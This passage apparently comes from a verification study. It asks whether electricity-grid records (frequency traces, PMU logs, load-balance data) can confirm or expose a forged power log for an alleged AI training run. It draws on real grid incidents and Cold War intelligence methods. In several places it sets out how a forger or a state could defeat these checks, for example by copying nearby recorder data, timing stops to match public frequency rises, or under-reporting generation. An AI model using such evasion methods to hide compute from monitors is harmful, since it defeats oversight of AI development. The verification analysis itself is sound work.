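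Copying real grid data into a forged log can leave signs. A log that matches a public archive to the last digit was probably copied from it. A PMU also reports many values a second, while a public archive may have only one, so the forger would have to invent the rest. If Garg and colleagues' results hold elsewhere, a trace copied from a distant city would show that city's rapid variations rather than the accused site's. Nobody appears to have tested these checks on forged PMU logs. A log that an intelligence service copied from its own recorder near the site would pass all of them.

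### Why a mismatch counts for more than a match

Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of genuine PMU logs would match a reliable reference, and that 70% of forged logs would too, because most forgers copy real data. A match would then multiply the odds that a log is genuine by 0.99 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, while a mismatch would multiply the odds that it is forged by 0.30 ÷ 0.01, or 30.

That result depends on genuine logs almost always matching, so the panel first has to rule out innocent causes of a mismatch. The most likely cause is a clock error. A log in the wrong time zone will match an hour or more away from its stated time, and if the clock was 40 seconds slow, the entire log will match 40 seconds away. The false GPS signals mentioned earlier, which *Time Synchronization Attack in Smart Grid* (2012) also describes, could shift a PMU's log in the same way. An examiner who searches several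 hours on either side of the stated time, and allows for a small constant error in frequency, should find the true match in all these cases. A forged log may have no match anywhere, or may match a different date.

Copying can also confuse the test, because if someone plays a recording aloud and records it again, the new file may contain two hums, one from each recording. A fault can also, in rare cases, split a synchronous grid into parts that run at different frequencies until operators reconnect them. During a split, a reference from one part won't match a recording from another.

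On-site generation is harder to rule out. Generators connected to the grid run at the grid's frequency, but a data center that has disconnected and runs on its own turbines has its own frequency, so a genuine recording made inside it would match no reference. On-site generation cannot explain a mismatch in a log from the utility's substation, where the instruments measure the grid itself. State A would also contradict its own file if it used this explanation for a mismatched video made in an hour when the readings show several hundred megawatts passing through the substation.

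## Would a real training run show up in the frequency of the whole grid?

Grid frequency can be used to date a log, and it also rises slightly when a large site stops drawing power. If state A's file shows a site cutting its demand by several hundred megawatts at a particular second, the panel can look for that rise in a frequency record that neither state made. Whether it would find one depends on the size of the run, the size of the grid and how suddenly the load changed.

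### From megawatts to millihertz

For a sudden change in load, the change in frequency is

Δf = ΔP / β

where ΔP is the change in load in megawatts, Δf is the change in frequency in millihertz (mHz), and β is the grid's frequency response, the number of megawatts that move the frequency by 1 mHz. A larger grid has a larger β because more generators share the imbalance. β also varies during the day as power plants start up and shut down.

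Two accidents in Northern Virginia give a rough value of β for the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronous grid that serves most of the eastern United States. In both, data centers switched to backup power after a fault on a high-voltage line. On July 10, 2024, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load and the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, according to NS Energy's account of NERC's investigation. On July 22, 2026, the grid lost about 3,800 MW and the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, according to Wharton. If the frequency was exactly 60 Hz before each accident, β was about 32 MW per mHz in 2024 (1,500 ÷ 47) and about 41 MW per mHz in 2026 (3,800 ÷ 92).

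Neither account gives the exact starting frequency. Ting Labs, a company with a network of 1.4 million electrical sensors, describes it as close to 60 Hz in 2026, but an error of even 10 mHz would change the result noticeably. It is also unclear how much of the lost load caused each peak. In 2024, about 1,260 MW dropped off at one moment and the rest at other times. In 2026, the utility, Dominion, recorded two waves of losses 67 seconds apart, and the peak may have followed only the first.

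| Load assumed to have caused the peak | β if frequency began at 59.990 Hz | β if it began at 60.000 Hz | β if it began at 60.010 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, largest single drop (1,260 MW) | 22 | 27 | 34 |
| 2024, whole loss (1,500 MW) | 26 | 32 | 41 |
| 2026, first wave (2,970 MW) | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| 2026, fall in PJM's load (3,779 MW) | 37 | 41 | 46 |
| 2026, both waves added (4,069 MW) | 40 | 44 | 50 |

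A working range of 30 to 40 MW per mHz is reasonable, although the true value could lie outside it. Within that range, a sudden stop of the 376 MW example would raise the frequency by about 9 to 13 mHz. Suddenly stopping a 10^25 FLOP run, at 3.8 MW, would raise it by about 0.1 mHz, and stopping a 10^24 FLOP run would raise it by about 0.01 mHz.

The same stop would be much easier to see on a smaller grid. Owens describes eight events in Texas in which faults near a large industrial site cut demand by about 400 to 700 MW, and the frequency rose as high as 60.11 Hz. If the largest loss caused the highest frequency, and the frequency began at 60 Hz, β was about 6 MW per mHz. The 376 MW example would then raise the Texas grid's frequency by about 60 mHz. Ireland's grid is smaller still, and in May 2025 it lost 387 MW of data center demand, close to the size of the example.

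On the Eastern Interconnection, a change of 10 mHz is unremarkable. Chaudhary and colleagues cite a NERC limit of 54 mHz, three times the 18 mHz target for ordinary variation. Frequency on other grids sometimes strays much further. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes an incident in which frequency was more than 100 mHz from normal for over five minutes.

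A sudden stop would stand out more because the whole rise in frequency would happen within seconds. But an unrelated factory shutting down at that moment could cause the same rise, so a single match would be weak evidence of a training run.

For the smaller runs, the measurements are also too coarse. The published peaks have three decimal places, so the smallest change they can show is 1 mHz, ten times the effect of a 10^25 run. Ting Labs does not state the accuracy of its sensors. Mohammadi and Saif (2026), in *The Role of High-Resolution Waveform Monitoring in Large-Load Disturbance Analysis*, tested an instrument that takes 51,200 samples a second, but they used an artificial copy of the July 2026 disturbance. That disturbance was a loss of nearly 4,000 MW, so detecting it does not show that the instrument could detect a loss a thousandth of that size. Even with a perfect instrument, a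 single stop would be hard to detect, because the grid's ordinary variation is more than a hundred times larger than the stop's effect.

### How outsiders detected the 2026 accident

The accident began at 07:56, when a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line near the Roundtable substation pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion's preliminary explanation is that the sleeve had overheated because someone had tightened nearby bolts incorrectly. About 28,800 amperes flowed through the fault until protective equipment disconnected the line two to three cycles later.

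The equipment then reconnected the line several times, by design, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault persisted, so the line tripped again each time. Data centers in two clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, switched to backup power. According to PJM, losing so much load raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers to disconnect from the grid. Operators and automatic equipment lowered the voltage, and the customers returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

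Ting Labs detected the start of the disturbance at 7:56:09, the same second the line opened in Dominion's timeline. Ting Labs' sensors recorded the rise in frequency across the whole Eastern Interconnection, including thousands of miles from Virginia. The strongest effects lasted about two minutes, and the frequency took about ten minutes to recover fully.

A network like this could give the panel an independent signal, because it belongs to neither the utility nor the grid operator. But its sensors measure frequency and voltage, not the load of any particular site. Ting Labs puts the lost load at about 3 gigawatts, close to the figure PJM released, but does not describe calculating this from its own measurements.

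Voltage is more useful than frequency for locating a sudden loss. The large dips and rises in voltage stayed mostly in northern Virginia and Maryland, although small rises reached the western edge of the grid. The panel could therefore use frequency readings from anywhere on state B's grid to check when a sudden loss occurred and roughly how large it was, but it would need voltage recorders near the accused site to check where it occurred.

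The accidents also show how a data center's own log might look. In 2024, the faulted line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centers count dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. Most of the lost load disappeared at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. An hourly log would show this clearly. Even if a site drawing 376 MW left the grid for only 30 minutes, its average for that hour would fall to 188 MW.

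### Mistakes in genuine records

PJM's and Dominion's records of the 2026 accident differ on the timing and, by up to 8%, on the load lost. An outside frequency record could settle the timing. At 30 to 40 MW per mHz, a separate loss of 1,099 MW should raise the frequency by about 27 to 37 mHz. If a recorder shows a rise of that size at 07:57:40, Dominion's timing is probably right; if it shows only the earlier rise, PJM's probably is.

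Some mistakes have nothing to do with the grid. In the first version of his slides, Wharton labeled a point on a chart "46225.33032", which is how a spreadsheet stores 7:55:40 on July 22, 2026. The later version gives the ordinary time. Slides by NERC (2019) and by Fritch (2019), in *EI Oscillation Event*, about a January 2019 disturbance label the local time as Eastern Daylight Time, which does not apply in winter. Their start time for the disturbance also differs from the one in NERC's final report by one second, and their end time differs by three seconds.

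Summaries of these events also differ. NERC found that the 2024 accident began with the failure of a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, while the National Laboratory of the Rockies attributes it to a lightning strike. For 2026, PJM reports that it brought its area back within limits in nine minutes, while Uptime Institute's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) puts the recovery at more than ten. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes effects as far away as Illinois, but Ting Labs found them even farther away.

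Before looking for such discrepancies in state A's file, the panel should decide how much it expects honest sources to differ, perhaps by 10% in the size of a loss and a minute in its timing. A wrong time zone label is a reason to ask for the original data. A logged loss of 376 MW with no matching change in grid frequency would be much more serious. Small mistakes are not evidence that a record is genuine, since a forger can add them deliberately.

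### Why a steady load leaves no mark

Frequency changes when generation and load are out of balance, and a steady load does not unbalance them. Within minutes of the start of the 376 MW example, power plants would be producing another 376 MW and the frequency would be back to normal. This steady load would not disturb it again for the rest of the 100 days. If the load instead built up over an hour, it would grow by about 6 MW a minute, and the grid's controls would correct for it as it grew, leaving almost nothing to find.

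Investigators therefore cannot use the grid's frequency to check state A's monthly bills or the steady load in its hourly readings. They can use it only to check sudden changes, and only if the file records the time of each change to within a few seconds. The extract from the operator's log might do that if its readings are frequent enough.

A long run would probably have many breakdowns, and the panel can average the frequency around all of them. Suppose the log shows 50 sudden stops, and the frequency normally drifts by about 5 mHz over the few seconds around any given moment. Averaging over the 50 stops reduces the random drift by a factor of √50, to about 0.7 mHz. A 10 mHz rise after every stop would remain at 10 mHz and be easy to see. If it is missing, the stops probably did not happen as the log shows. The site's batteries could not explain the missing rise, because the log covers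 the power that crossed the grid connection, which already includes the effect of any batteries.

Each stop in the 10^25 run would raise the grid's frequency by only 0.1 mHz. The panel would need to average about 22,500 stops before the rise was three times as large as the remaining drift, and no run would break down that often.

A forger could pass this test by searching a public frequency archive for sudden rises of about 10 mHz and placing the log's stops at those times. But each of those rises had a real cause, such as a factory shutting down. If another operator's records explain most of them, the panel should suspect the log.

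### Averaging a swing that repeats

Training steps happen far more often than breakdowns. A 100-day run with one step every two seconds has 4.3 million steps, and in the 376 MW example, the load could swing by up to 193 MW at each one. Suppose a smaller swing moves the frequency by only 0.1 mHz, while random variation from one step to the next is 1 mHz. Averaging over 10,000 steps, or about five and a half hours, would reduce the random variation to 0.01 mHz, a tenth of the signal.

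This works only if the analyst knows when each step begins. Chaudhary and colleagues treat step length as stable throughout a run. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume that it varies randomly by about 10%. With that much variation, the timing error grows to about half a step after 25 steps, since 10% × √25 is 50%. An analyst who averaged at a fixed interval would then start to cancel the signal.

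A log that recorded the site's power several times a second would solve this problem. The panel could line up the frequency record with each swing in the log, and if the swings were irregularly timed, an accidental match would be less likely.

A repeating swing would also be some evidence that the site was training a model, but not proof, because arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators have caused repeating swings too.

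### The Florida turbine

On January 11, 2019, such a swing spread far from a power plant in Florida. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) traces it to a bad electrical connection at the plant, which made a turbine's controls underestimate the plant's output. The controls closed the steam valves to protect the turbine, then reopened them, and repeated this about every four seconds, making the turbine's output swing by about 200 MW. Engineers call this a forced oscillation because one machine keeps driving it.

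The swing lasted 18 minutes and spread across the Eastern Interconnection. In New England, power flows swung by about 50 MW. FNET's recorders measured how far the voltage angle moved in four places. Frequency is the rate at which that angle changes, so multiplying a 0.25 Hz swing in degrees by 2π × 0.25 ÷ 360 converts it to a swing in hertz.

| Place | Swing in angle | Approximate swing in frequency |
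|---|---|---|
| Miami, Florida | 9.26° | 40 mHz |
| Norcross, Georgia | 3.44° | 15 mHz |
| Fulton, New York | 2.18° | 10 mHz |
| Newport News, Virginia | 1.81° | 8 mHz |

A single loss of 200 MW would move the frequency by only 5 to 7 mHz. The repeated swing had a larger effect because of resonance. Groups of generators in different parts of a grid naturally swing against each other at certain frequencies, called modes. A machine that pushes at the right moments can build up such a swing, like a parent pushing a child on a playground swing. One of the eastern grid's modes lies near 0.25 Hz, and a machine in Florida can drive it strongly. NERC's third condition for severe resonance is that the mode be poorly damped, meaning its swings die away slowly. The eastern mode was well damped, which probably kept the resonance from being more severe.

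A training run's load could swing at the same frequency. The main eastern modes have periods of about three to six and a half seconds, and some training steps would take that long. The swing of up to 193 MW in the 376 MW example is almost as large as the turbine's. If the site had a similar position on the grid and did nothing to smooth its load, operators hundreds of miles away would probably notice. The load of the 10^25 run would swing by at most 1.9 MW. By proportion, that would move the frequency in New York by about 0.1 mHz, which only long averaging could reveal.

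### What the simulations predict

Chaudhary and colleagues calculated how many H100s a grid could accommodate before swings in the chips' power draw moved its frequency by 50 mHz. They used a standard model of the New England grid with 6.1 gigawatts of load and a mode at 0.6 Hz, which matches a training step of 1.67 seconds. With moderate damping, the limit was 111,500 chips at that step length and 423,500 when the step took 2 seconds.

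By proportion, the 289,000 chips in the 376 MW example would cause a swing of about 130 mHz in the first case and 34 mHz in the second. A third of a second per step would make almost a fourfold difference. These are upper estimates, for the same reasons that the 193 MW swing is.

Ko and Zhu simulated two larger grids. In a model of the western United States with 60.8 gigawatts of load, they placed seven data centers of 1 gigawatt each. Only a fifth of each site's load fluctuated, falling by about 30% while the chips exchanged results. The frequency swung by up to about 200 mHz from lowest to highest. In a model of part of the Eastern Interconnection, with 27.7 gigawatts of load and three such data centers, it swung by up to about 100 mHz.

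In both simulations, the size of the swings depended more on how closely the timing of the training steps matched the grid's modes than on any simple measure of the grid's strength. Halving the generators' inertia, their resistance to changes in speed, more than doubled the western swings. Replacing seven generators with renewable sources reduced inertia even further, but it made the swings smaller than in the original grid because it also removed a mode near 1 Hz.

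A panel should not take these millihertz figures as predictions for a real site. Both of Ko and Zhu's models contain unstable modes, whose swings grow without any outside push. A real grid could not run normally for long that way, so the models probably exaggerate the effect. Measurements from the newest data centers were also not public. Researchers from Amazon's cloud business and Meta reviewed the simulated loads and found them consistent with their experience, which supports the shape of the load but not the response of the grid.

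*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) found large effects even in models without unstable modes. In one model, a 150 MW data center shared a small grid with other customers. Strengthening that grid's connection to the outside reduced the voltage swings. With the weakest connection, the grid stayed stable under a load that swung by 70 MW either side of its average but became unstable at 80 MW.

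They also found that a slow training step can excite a faster mode, because an abrupt change in load contains faster components, called harmonics, at multiples of the step's frequency. In their second model, the third harmonic of steps at about 0.20 Hz and the fifth harmonic of steps at about 0.12 Hz both drove a mode near 0.60 Hz. A panel that looked only at the frequency of the training steps could miss this effect.

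Some power swings in data centers are too fast to spread in this way. Krajacic and colleagues describe fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz while chips calculate, and Chaudhary and colleagues place oscillations caused by power converters above 10 Hz. These are well above the frequencies at which distant groups of generators swing against each other, so the panel would need a fast recorder near the site to detect them.

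### Tracing a swing to its source

Even an obvious swing can be hard to trace. During the 2019 disturbance, the telephone hotline between grid operators was out of order, so they called each other one at a time and passed on some wrong information. They confirmed the source only several hours after the plant's staff shut down the turbine. Most of the tools available to operators failed to locate the source, although NERC considers FNET one of the most effective tools for understanding how far the disturbance spread.

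The largest swings can occur far from the machine that causes them. In November 2016, many generating units in the Tennessee Valley oscillated although the source was in Georgia, according to NASPI (2018), a forum for PMU specialists. In 2019, poorly adjusted controls kept a generator far from Florida oscillating for about ten seconds after the Florida turbine had stopped. An analyst who looked only at those seconds might have blamed the wrong plant.

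Some methods find the source of an oscillation by tracing its energy back along the power lines, since the machine driving the oscillation sends energy into the grid and other equipment absorbs it. This requires PMU measurements of power on many lines, which state B's operator would have to provide. Frequency recorders in embassies could show that an oscillation existed and where it was strongest, but probably could not trace it to one building.

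Training at several sites makes the task harder. Krajacic and colleagues simulated two data centers in the same area with equal swings. The combined voltage swing was nearly double that of one site when both followed the same rhythm, but only about 3% of it when the second ran half a cycle behind the first. State B could in theory hide two runs this way, but it would have to keep their steps coordinated for months, and nobody has reported a real case.

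### The effect of smoothing and poor grid models

Smoothing at the data center weakens the signal. If it removed 90% of the 193 MW swing, about 19 MW would remain. The panel would need 100 times as many steps to detect this with the same confidence, because the benefit of averaging grows with the square root of the number of steps. A test that took ten minutes without smoothing would take almost 17 hours. That is still short compared with a 100-day run, but the panel would have to know the timing of the steps throughout the test.

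When Ko and Zhu reduced the fluctuations by 50% to 90%, the frequency swings also shrank, but beyond a certain point further smoothing helped little. They found that increasing the generators' damping by 20% to 80% helped much less. Because smoothing can also make a sudden stop gradual, the panel should check the utility's log before deciding how the frequency should have changed. If the log shows a sharp drop in power, smoothing cannot explain why the frequency didn't rise.

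The panel would also need a good model of state B's grid to predict how large a repeating swing should be. Even NERC's models vary in accuracy. NASPI reports that simulations of oscillations were reasonable for the western and Texas grids but less so for the eastern one. In 2019, the oscillation grew stronger across the eastern grid even though the turbine's own swing stayed the same size, and NERC could not explain why.

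Models of data centers are worse. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*, on NERC's Level 3 alert of May 2026, reports that NERC examined about 33,282 MW of operating data center load and that grid models could not predict how the facilities behind 77% of it would behave during a disturbance. In the alert, NERC asks utilities and grid operators to find out how quickly each site can change its load, how its protective equipment reacts and what backup power it has. Owens notes that the alert is not an enforceable standard.

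With models this uncertain, the panel should calculate a range for the expected swing, using the most and least favorable step lengths and grid conditions. If even the smallest plausible swing would be visible in an independent record, and no swing appears there, state A's account of the load is probably false. This test might work for the 376 MW example on a small grid or with a log detailed enough to time each step. For the 10^25 and 10^24 runs, the smallest plausible swing would almost always be too small to measure, so the panel would learn very little from finding nothing.

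## Would regional balancing data contradict a forged load?

A steady load leaves no mark on the grid's frequency, but power plants still have to supply it every hour. For any region,

load = generation − net exports

where net exports are the power leaving the region minus the power entering it, and load includes losses in the wires.

Suppose the region around the site generates 10,000 MW and imports 500 MW, so its load is 10,500 MW. A forger who adds 376 MW at one site can balance these accounts in three ways.

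| Where the 376 MW goes | What the region's accounts must show | Who else has records |
|---|---|---|
| Extra generation | 10,376 MW generated instead of 10,000 | Owners of the power plants, their fuel suppliers |
| Extra imports | 876 MW imported instead of 500 | Neighboring grid operators |
| Less load elsewhere | 10,124 MW used by all other customers instead of 10,500 | Those customers and their utilities |

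The third choice is the easiest because it doesn't change the region's published total. State A can claim that the site was part of the 10,500 MW all along. But then the region's other customers together must have used 376 MW less than usual for 100 days. The panel can check whether the weather or the calendar explains the drop.

### What the neighbors measure

Extra imports are the easiest of the three to disprove, because the neighbors keep their own records of the border flows. These flows are also the main input to the area control error (ACE). NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) gives the formula as

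ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

| Term | Meaning | Who else knows it |
|---|---|---|
| NI_A | Actual net exports | The neighboring operators |
| NI_S | Scheduled net exports | The neighbors and the companies trading the power |
| F_A | Actual frequency | Anyone with a recorder on the same grid |
| F_S | Scheduled frequency, normally 60 Hz | Every operator on the grid |
| B | The help the area owes the grid when frequency is off, in MW per 0.1 Hz (always negative) | Mainly the operator itself |
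| I_ME | Correction for errors in the border meters, normally near zero | Mainly the operator itself |

In NERC's example, an area with a B of −50 has bought 300 MW but is receiving 310 MW, and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. Imports count as negative exports, so the ACE is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = −10 + 5 = −5 MW. The area is taking 10 MW more than it bought, but it should be absorbing about 5 MW of that because the frequency is high, so it is only 5 MW short.

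Now suppose the 376 MW site switches on in this area without warning, and the frequency falls from 60 Hz to 59.99 Hz. The area's own generators supply about 5 MW of the added load, and the other 371 MW flows in from the neighbors. The ACE is −371 − 5 = −376 MW. Almost all the power for the site passes through meters that the neighbors also read. The accident of July 2026 had the opposite effect. When the Virginia data centers dropped off the grid, PJM's net exports jumped from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds, according to Wharton.

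This evidence lasts only a few minutes. Once the operator raises generation, the border flows return to schedule and the ACE to about zero. The formula has no term for load, so three months of normal ACE readings are equally consistent with a busy site and an idle one.

The border flows remain useful for much longer. EIA (2016), a user guide from the US Energy Information Administration, notes that American operators must agree with each neighbor on the actual hourly flow between them by the end of the next business day. If state B's neighbors follow a similar rule, they would have settled these figures months before anyone made an accusation. A log that shows 376 MW more imports than the neighbors' copies would then be highly suspect.

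However, NERC explains that both sides use one agreed meter at each border, so the two copies are not independent measurements. If that meter is faulty, both copies will be wrong. The neighbor may also be state A itself.

### Public records of regional load

Several organizations publish regional figures that anyone could have downloaded before the dispute.

The US EIA collects hourly data from every balancing area in the 48 contiguous states. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide to this dataset, lists demand, generation in total and by energy source, and the flow to each neighbor. Some large areas also report demand for smaller regions within them. Under the timetable in the 2016 guide, demand appeared about an hour and a half after the hour ended, total generation and interchange the next morning, and the flow to each neighbor after two days. Operators could correct the figures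 later.

PJM publishes the load of each utility's zone once a month. It calculates the load by adding the power that flows in through the zone's border meters, the output of generators inside the zone, and, for some utilities, a share of the losses on the highest-voltage lines (PJM, 2026). Utilities should enter each day's figures within ten days and finish corrections by the tenth of the next month. But they can edit the three previous months freely, and PJM can change older figures on their behalf. Unless the utility explains its edits, PJM can see that something changed but cannot easily tell which values did. The panel should therefore look for copies that outsiders downloaded on different dates.

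Early versions of these figures contain estimates. According to Dominion Energy's *Hourly Energy Settlement*, two business days after the electricity is used, the utility sends PJM a first estimate of each supplier's hourly load, based partly on estimated meter readings.

European grid operators use the ENTSO-E Transparency Platform to publish the load, the generation by fuel and the flow across each border for every bidding zone. A bidding zone is an area with a single wholesale price, and it often covers a whole country. Operators meter the large power plants and the border lines, then derive the load from those readings (Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues, 2026, *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone*).

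Other governments decide how much to release. China publishes its national electricity consumption monthly. The 376 MW example would be roughly 0.03% of that total, so nobody could find it there. Russia's state-owned grid operator has published hourly figures for its regional power systems. These are detailed enough for the kind of test described below, but they come from the state.

### How far the public figures can be trusted

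Even honest operators publish figures that do not add up. Pirlet and colleagues find that the generation, load and border flows reported for European zones are sometimes out of balance by thousands of megawatts, and that no operator documents the uncertainty of its data. Catalyst Cooperative notes that in the American data, the sum of generation by energy source is usually close to the reported total, but for some small areas the sum is off by a factor of ten or more. In 2016, PJM's reported border flows did not match those of any of its eight neighbors, because PJM was sending the EIA its real-time readings instead of the figures it had agreed on with them.

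Some mismatches come from contracts. The Bonneville Power Administration, which operates a balancing area in the Pacific Northwest, reported exchanging power with a Montana wind farm because it had bought the farm's electricity, although the farm was connected to a different operator's grid. If a panel mistook such a purchase for a physical flow, it might think it had found the extra imports behind state A's file.

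Comparing two official datasets can also be misleading. The EIA's hourly generation figures do not add up to its monthly and annual ones because they cover different power plants (EIA, 2025). New York's grid operator does not meter most of the state's solar farms, so the hourly data leaves them out. California's grid operator meters four power plants in Mexico, so the hourly data includes them, but the annual data does not. A panel that found a gap of several hundred megawatts between two datasets would first have to check which plants each one covered.

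Pirlet and colleagues tested how well software could repair such data. The true values behind real records are unknown, so they simulated European grids of 6 to 35 zones and added random errors of 50 to 300 MW to the readings. On the largest grid, their method cut the typical error in a reading from 141 to 79 MW. They then hid all the generation figures for six zones but left the loads and border flows visible. Every method they tried could recover a hidden zone's total generation only to within 360 to 610 MW.

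An error of that size is about as large as the 376 MW example, so a single hour of data from one zone would be weak evidence either way. Averaging over 100 days would shrink random errors like the simulated ones. It would reduce real errors less, because they persist from hour to hour and each operator's figures have their own bias. But if an operator always reports 500 MW too much, the excess cancels out when the panel compares that operator's figures before, during and after the alleged run.

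### Looking for a step

Just before the July 2026 accident, the load was 17,448 MW in Dominion's Virginia zone and 99,984 MW across PJM. The 376 MW example would be 2.2% of the zone's load and 0.4% of PJM's. The zone's load varies by far more than this for ordinary reasons, and it reached 25,192 MW on a hot day earlier that month. The panel therefore has to remove the effects of weather and calendar before it can look for the run.

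A regression does this by estimating how each factor affects load. For day t, let

L_t = a + weather_t + calendar_t + growth_t + s × D_t + u_t

where L_t is the average load that day, a is a constant, D_t is 1 during the alleged run and 0 otherwise, and u_t is the error left over. The quantity of interest is s, the number of megawatts by which load was higher during the run than the other factors can explain. If the site was an addition to the region's load, s should be near 376. If state A invented it, s should be near zero.

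PJM's forecasting model uses temperature, humidity, wind, cloud cover and the previous day's weather, along with the day of the week, the month and holidays. A panel could build a similar model from public weather records.

Demand growth complicates the comparison in a region like this one. The zone's record peak rose by about 3,000 MW between 2022 and 2026, or roughly 200 MW every 100 days. The load in State A's file is easier to distinguish from ordinary growth because it disappears after three months, which growth would not do.

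How small a step the panel could see depends on the errors. Let σ be the typical size of a day's error and φ the correlation between one day's error and the next. With n₁ days inside the run and n₂ outside it, the uncertainty in s is approximately

σ × √[(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]

The correlation matters because a model that underestimates load on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday too, so the second day adds little new information. 100 days provide only as much information as about 18 independent days if φ is 0.7, and about five if φ is 0.9.

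State A's file covers a year, with 100 days inside the run and 265 outside. The table gives the smallest step that would be three times the uncertainty. The error sizes and correlations are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any forecaster's accuracy.

| Region | Assumed daily error | Independent errors | φ = 0.7 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion zone | 1% (174 MW) | 60 MW | 150 MW | 270 MW |
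| Dominion zone | 2% (349 MW) | 120 MW | 290 MW | 540 MW |
| All of PJM | 1% (1,000 MW) | 350 MW | 840 MW | 1,530 MW |
| All of PJM | 2% (2,000 MW) | 700 MW | 1,680 MW | 3,070 MW |

The 376 MW example would be visible in Dominion's zone in five of the six cases. Across all of PJM it would be visible only if the model were very accurate and its errors unrelated from day to day, which is unlikely. The panel therefore needs data for the smallest region that contains the site.

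Suppose the panel uses the zone's data, with errors of 2% and a φ of 0.7, and estimates s at 20 MW. The uncertainty in that estimate is about 97 MW. If the errors are normally distributed, this estimate would be several hundred times more likely if the load had not risen than if it had risen by 376 MW. That would be strong evidence against state A's file, provided the zone's data has not been falsified.

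When errors are strongly correlated, the panel can detect a smaller load by looking at the beginning and end of the run. With a φ of 0.9, the model's error hardly changes from one day to the next, so a sudden jump stands out. With 2% errors, the smallest visible step in Dominion's zone would fall from 540 to about 330 MW if the load took no more than a day to start and no more than a day to stop. This method works for state A's file, which shows an abrupt plateau, but not for a site that took weeks to fill with chips.

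The panel could also add the loads of neighboring zones to the model. These zones have similar weather, so if the model mispredicts load during a hot spell, its errors should go in the same direction in all of them. A training run at one site would raise the load only in its own zone.

In a zone with many data centers, even a clear step in load could come from another data center that opened that spring. Each year PJM asks utilities about load changes of 50 MW or more that it may not know about, including each site's location, type and expected start date. With similar reports from state B's region, the panel could first remove the known changes, and then check whether the utility had ever expected a customer as large as the one in state A's file. But PJM keeps details of individual customers confidential, so the panel would need the operator's cooperation.

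### Runs too small to find

The same method is useless for the smaller runs. A 10^25 FLOP run at 3.8 MW would be 0.02% of the load in Dominion's zone, and a 10^24 FLOP run at 0.4 MW would be 0.002%. The weather model is wrong by hundreds of megawatts, which would hide either run even though PJM accepts load figures to the nearest kilowatt-hour.

With 2% errors and a φ of 0.7, a step must be about 1.7% of a region's load to be visible. The 3.8 MW run would show up only in an area that uses less than about 230 MW, and the 0.4 MW run only in one that uses less than about 24 MW. Few public datasets cover areas that small. More data would not solve the problem either, because to see a 3.8 MW step in Dominion's zone, the panel would need a run and a comparison period about 5,900 times as long.

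For an alleged run of this size, the regional load would look flat whether or not the records were forged, so the panel should not treat a flat load as evidence of forgery.

### When regional data cannot settle the dispute

The step test assumes that the figure for the region's load is honest, but State B's operator may have a reason to falsify it. Load is usually calculated from generation and border flows, so the operator could hide a real 376 MW run just by reporting 376 MW less generation. The calculated load would fall by the same amount, the accounts would still balance, and they would match the neighbors' border meters. The panel would need separate evidence of the power plants' output, such as the fuel they burned.

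Data from neighboring grids is also of little help if the region hardly trades power with them. Texas and Quebec each have a grid with a single operator, and NERC notes that these operators have to control only frequency, not the exchange with neighbors. On an isolated grid, load equals generation, and a single operator may hold all the records of both.

A relabeled cryptocurrency mine would also defeat the test, because its load would produce a real step of the right size at the right time.

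The panel could also mistake a genuine file for a forgery. If a smelter closed in the same week that a real training run began, the region's total load would hardly change. A government that controlled both could arrange this. Before concluding that a missing step means a forged file, the panel should check whether any large customer shut down around the start of the alleged run.

### Rebuilding a secret grid

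Intelligence analysts have estimated a site's electricity supply without cooperation from the state that ran it. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Henry Lowenhaupt's 1967 article in the CIA's internal journal, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves did this for Soviet nuclear plants in the Ural Mountains. The CIA wanted to know how much power the plants used because their output of bomb material was directly proportional to their power use.

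One group of CIA economists used the balance identity. They estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted ordinary consumption, and attributed the rest to the nuclear plants. Reeves, who had once controlled power flows for Boston's electric utility, instead tried to establish which lines and power stations supplied each site. Managers doubted that either method would give reliable results, because the Soviet Union treated the Urals power system as secret and censored everything published about it.

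In August 1958, Reeves found a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the regional grid's control room in Sverdlovsk. The wall behind the operators held a large diagram of power stations, lines and substations. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the picture, but Reeves worked out the diagram in stages.

1. He recognized one unusually long panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm, because its lines joined in the same pattern as in a diagram from a Soviet trade journal.
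2. He followed the lines to the next stations, using published reports of which lines the Soviets had built and how long they were.
3. He checked the generators. A British delegation had visited two power stations in 1957 and counted five and eight turbines, and the matching panels had five and eight symbols.
4. He compared the lines with photographs from balloons that had drifted over the region, which showed the clearings cut through the forest for them.

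Reeves solved a long-standing puzzle using the published length of one power line. A Soviet anniversary book said that the first line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. He counted among his sources 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports from delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs, though Lowenhaupt thought this count might be low.

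In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the Verkh Neyvinsk plant was supplied with 1,000 MW, give or take 15%, and the plutonium site at Kyshtym with 150 MW, give or take 30%. He thought an unidentified nuclear site near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW.

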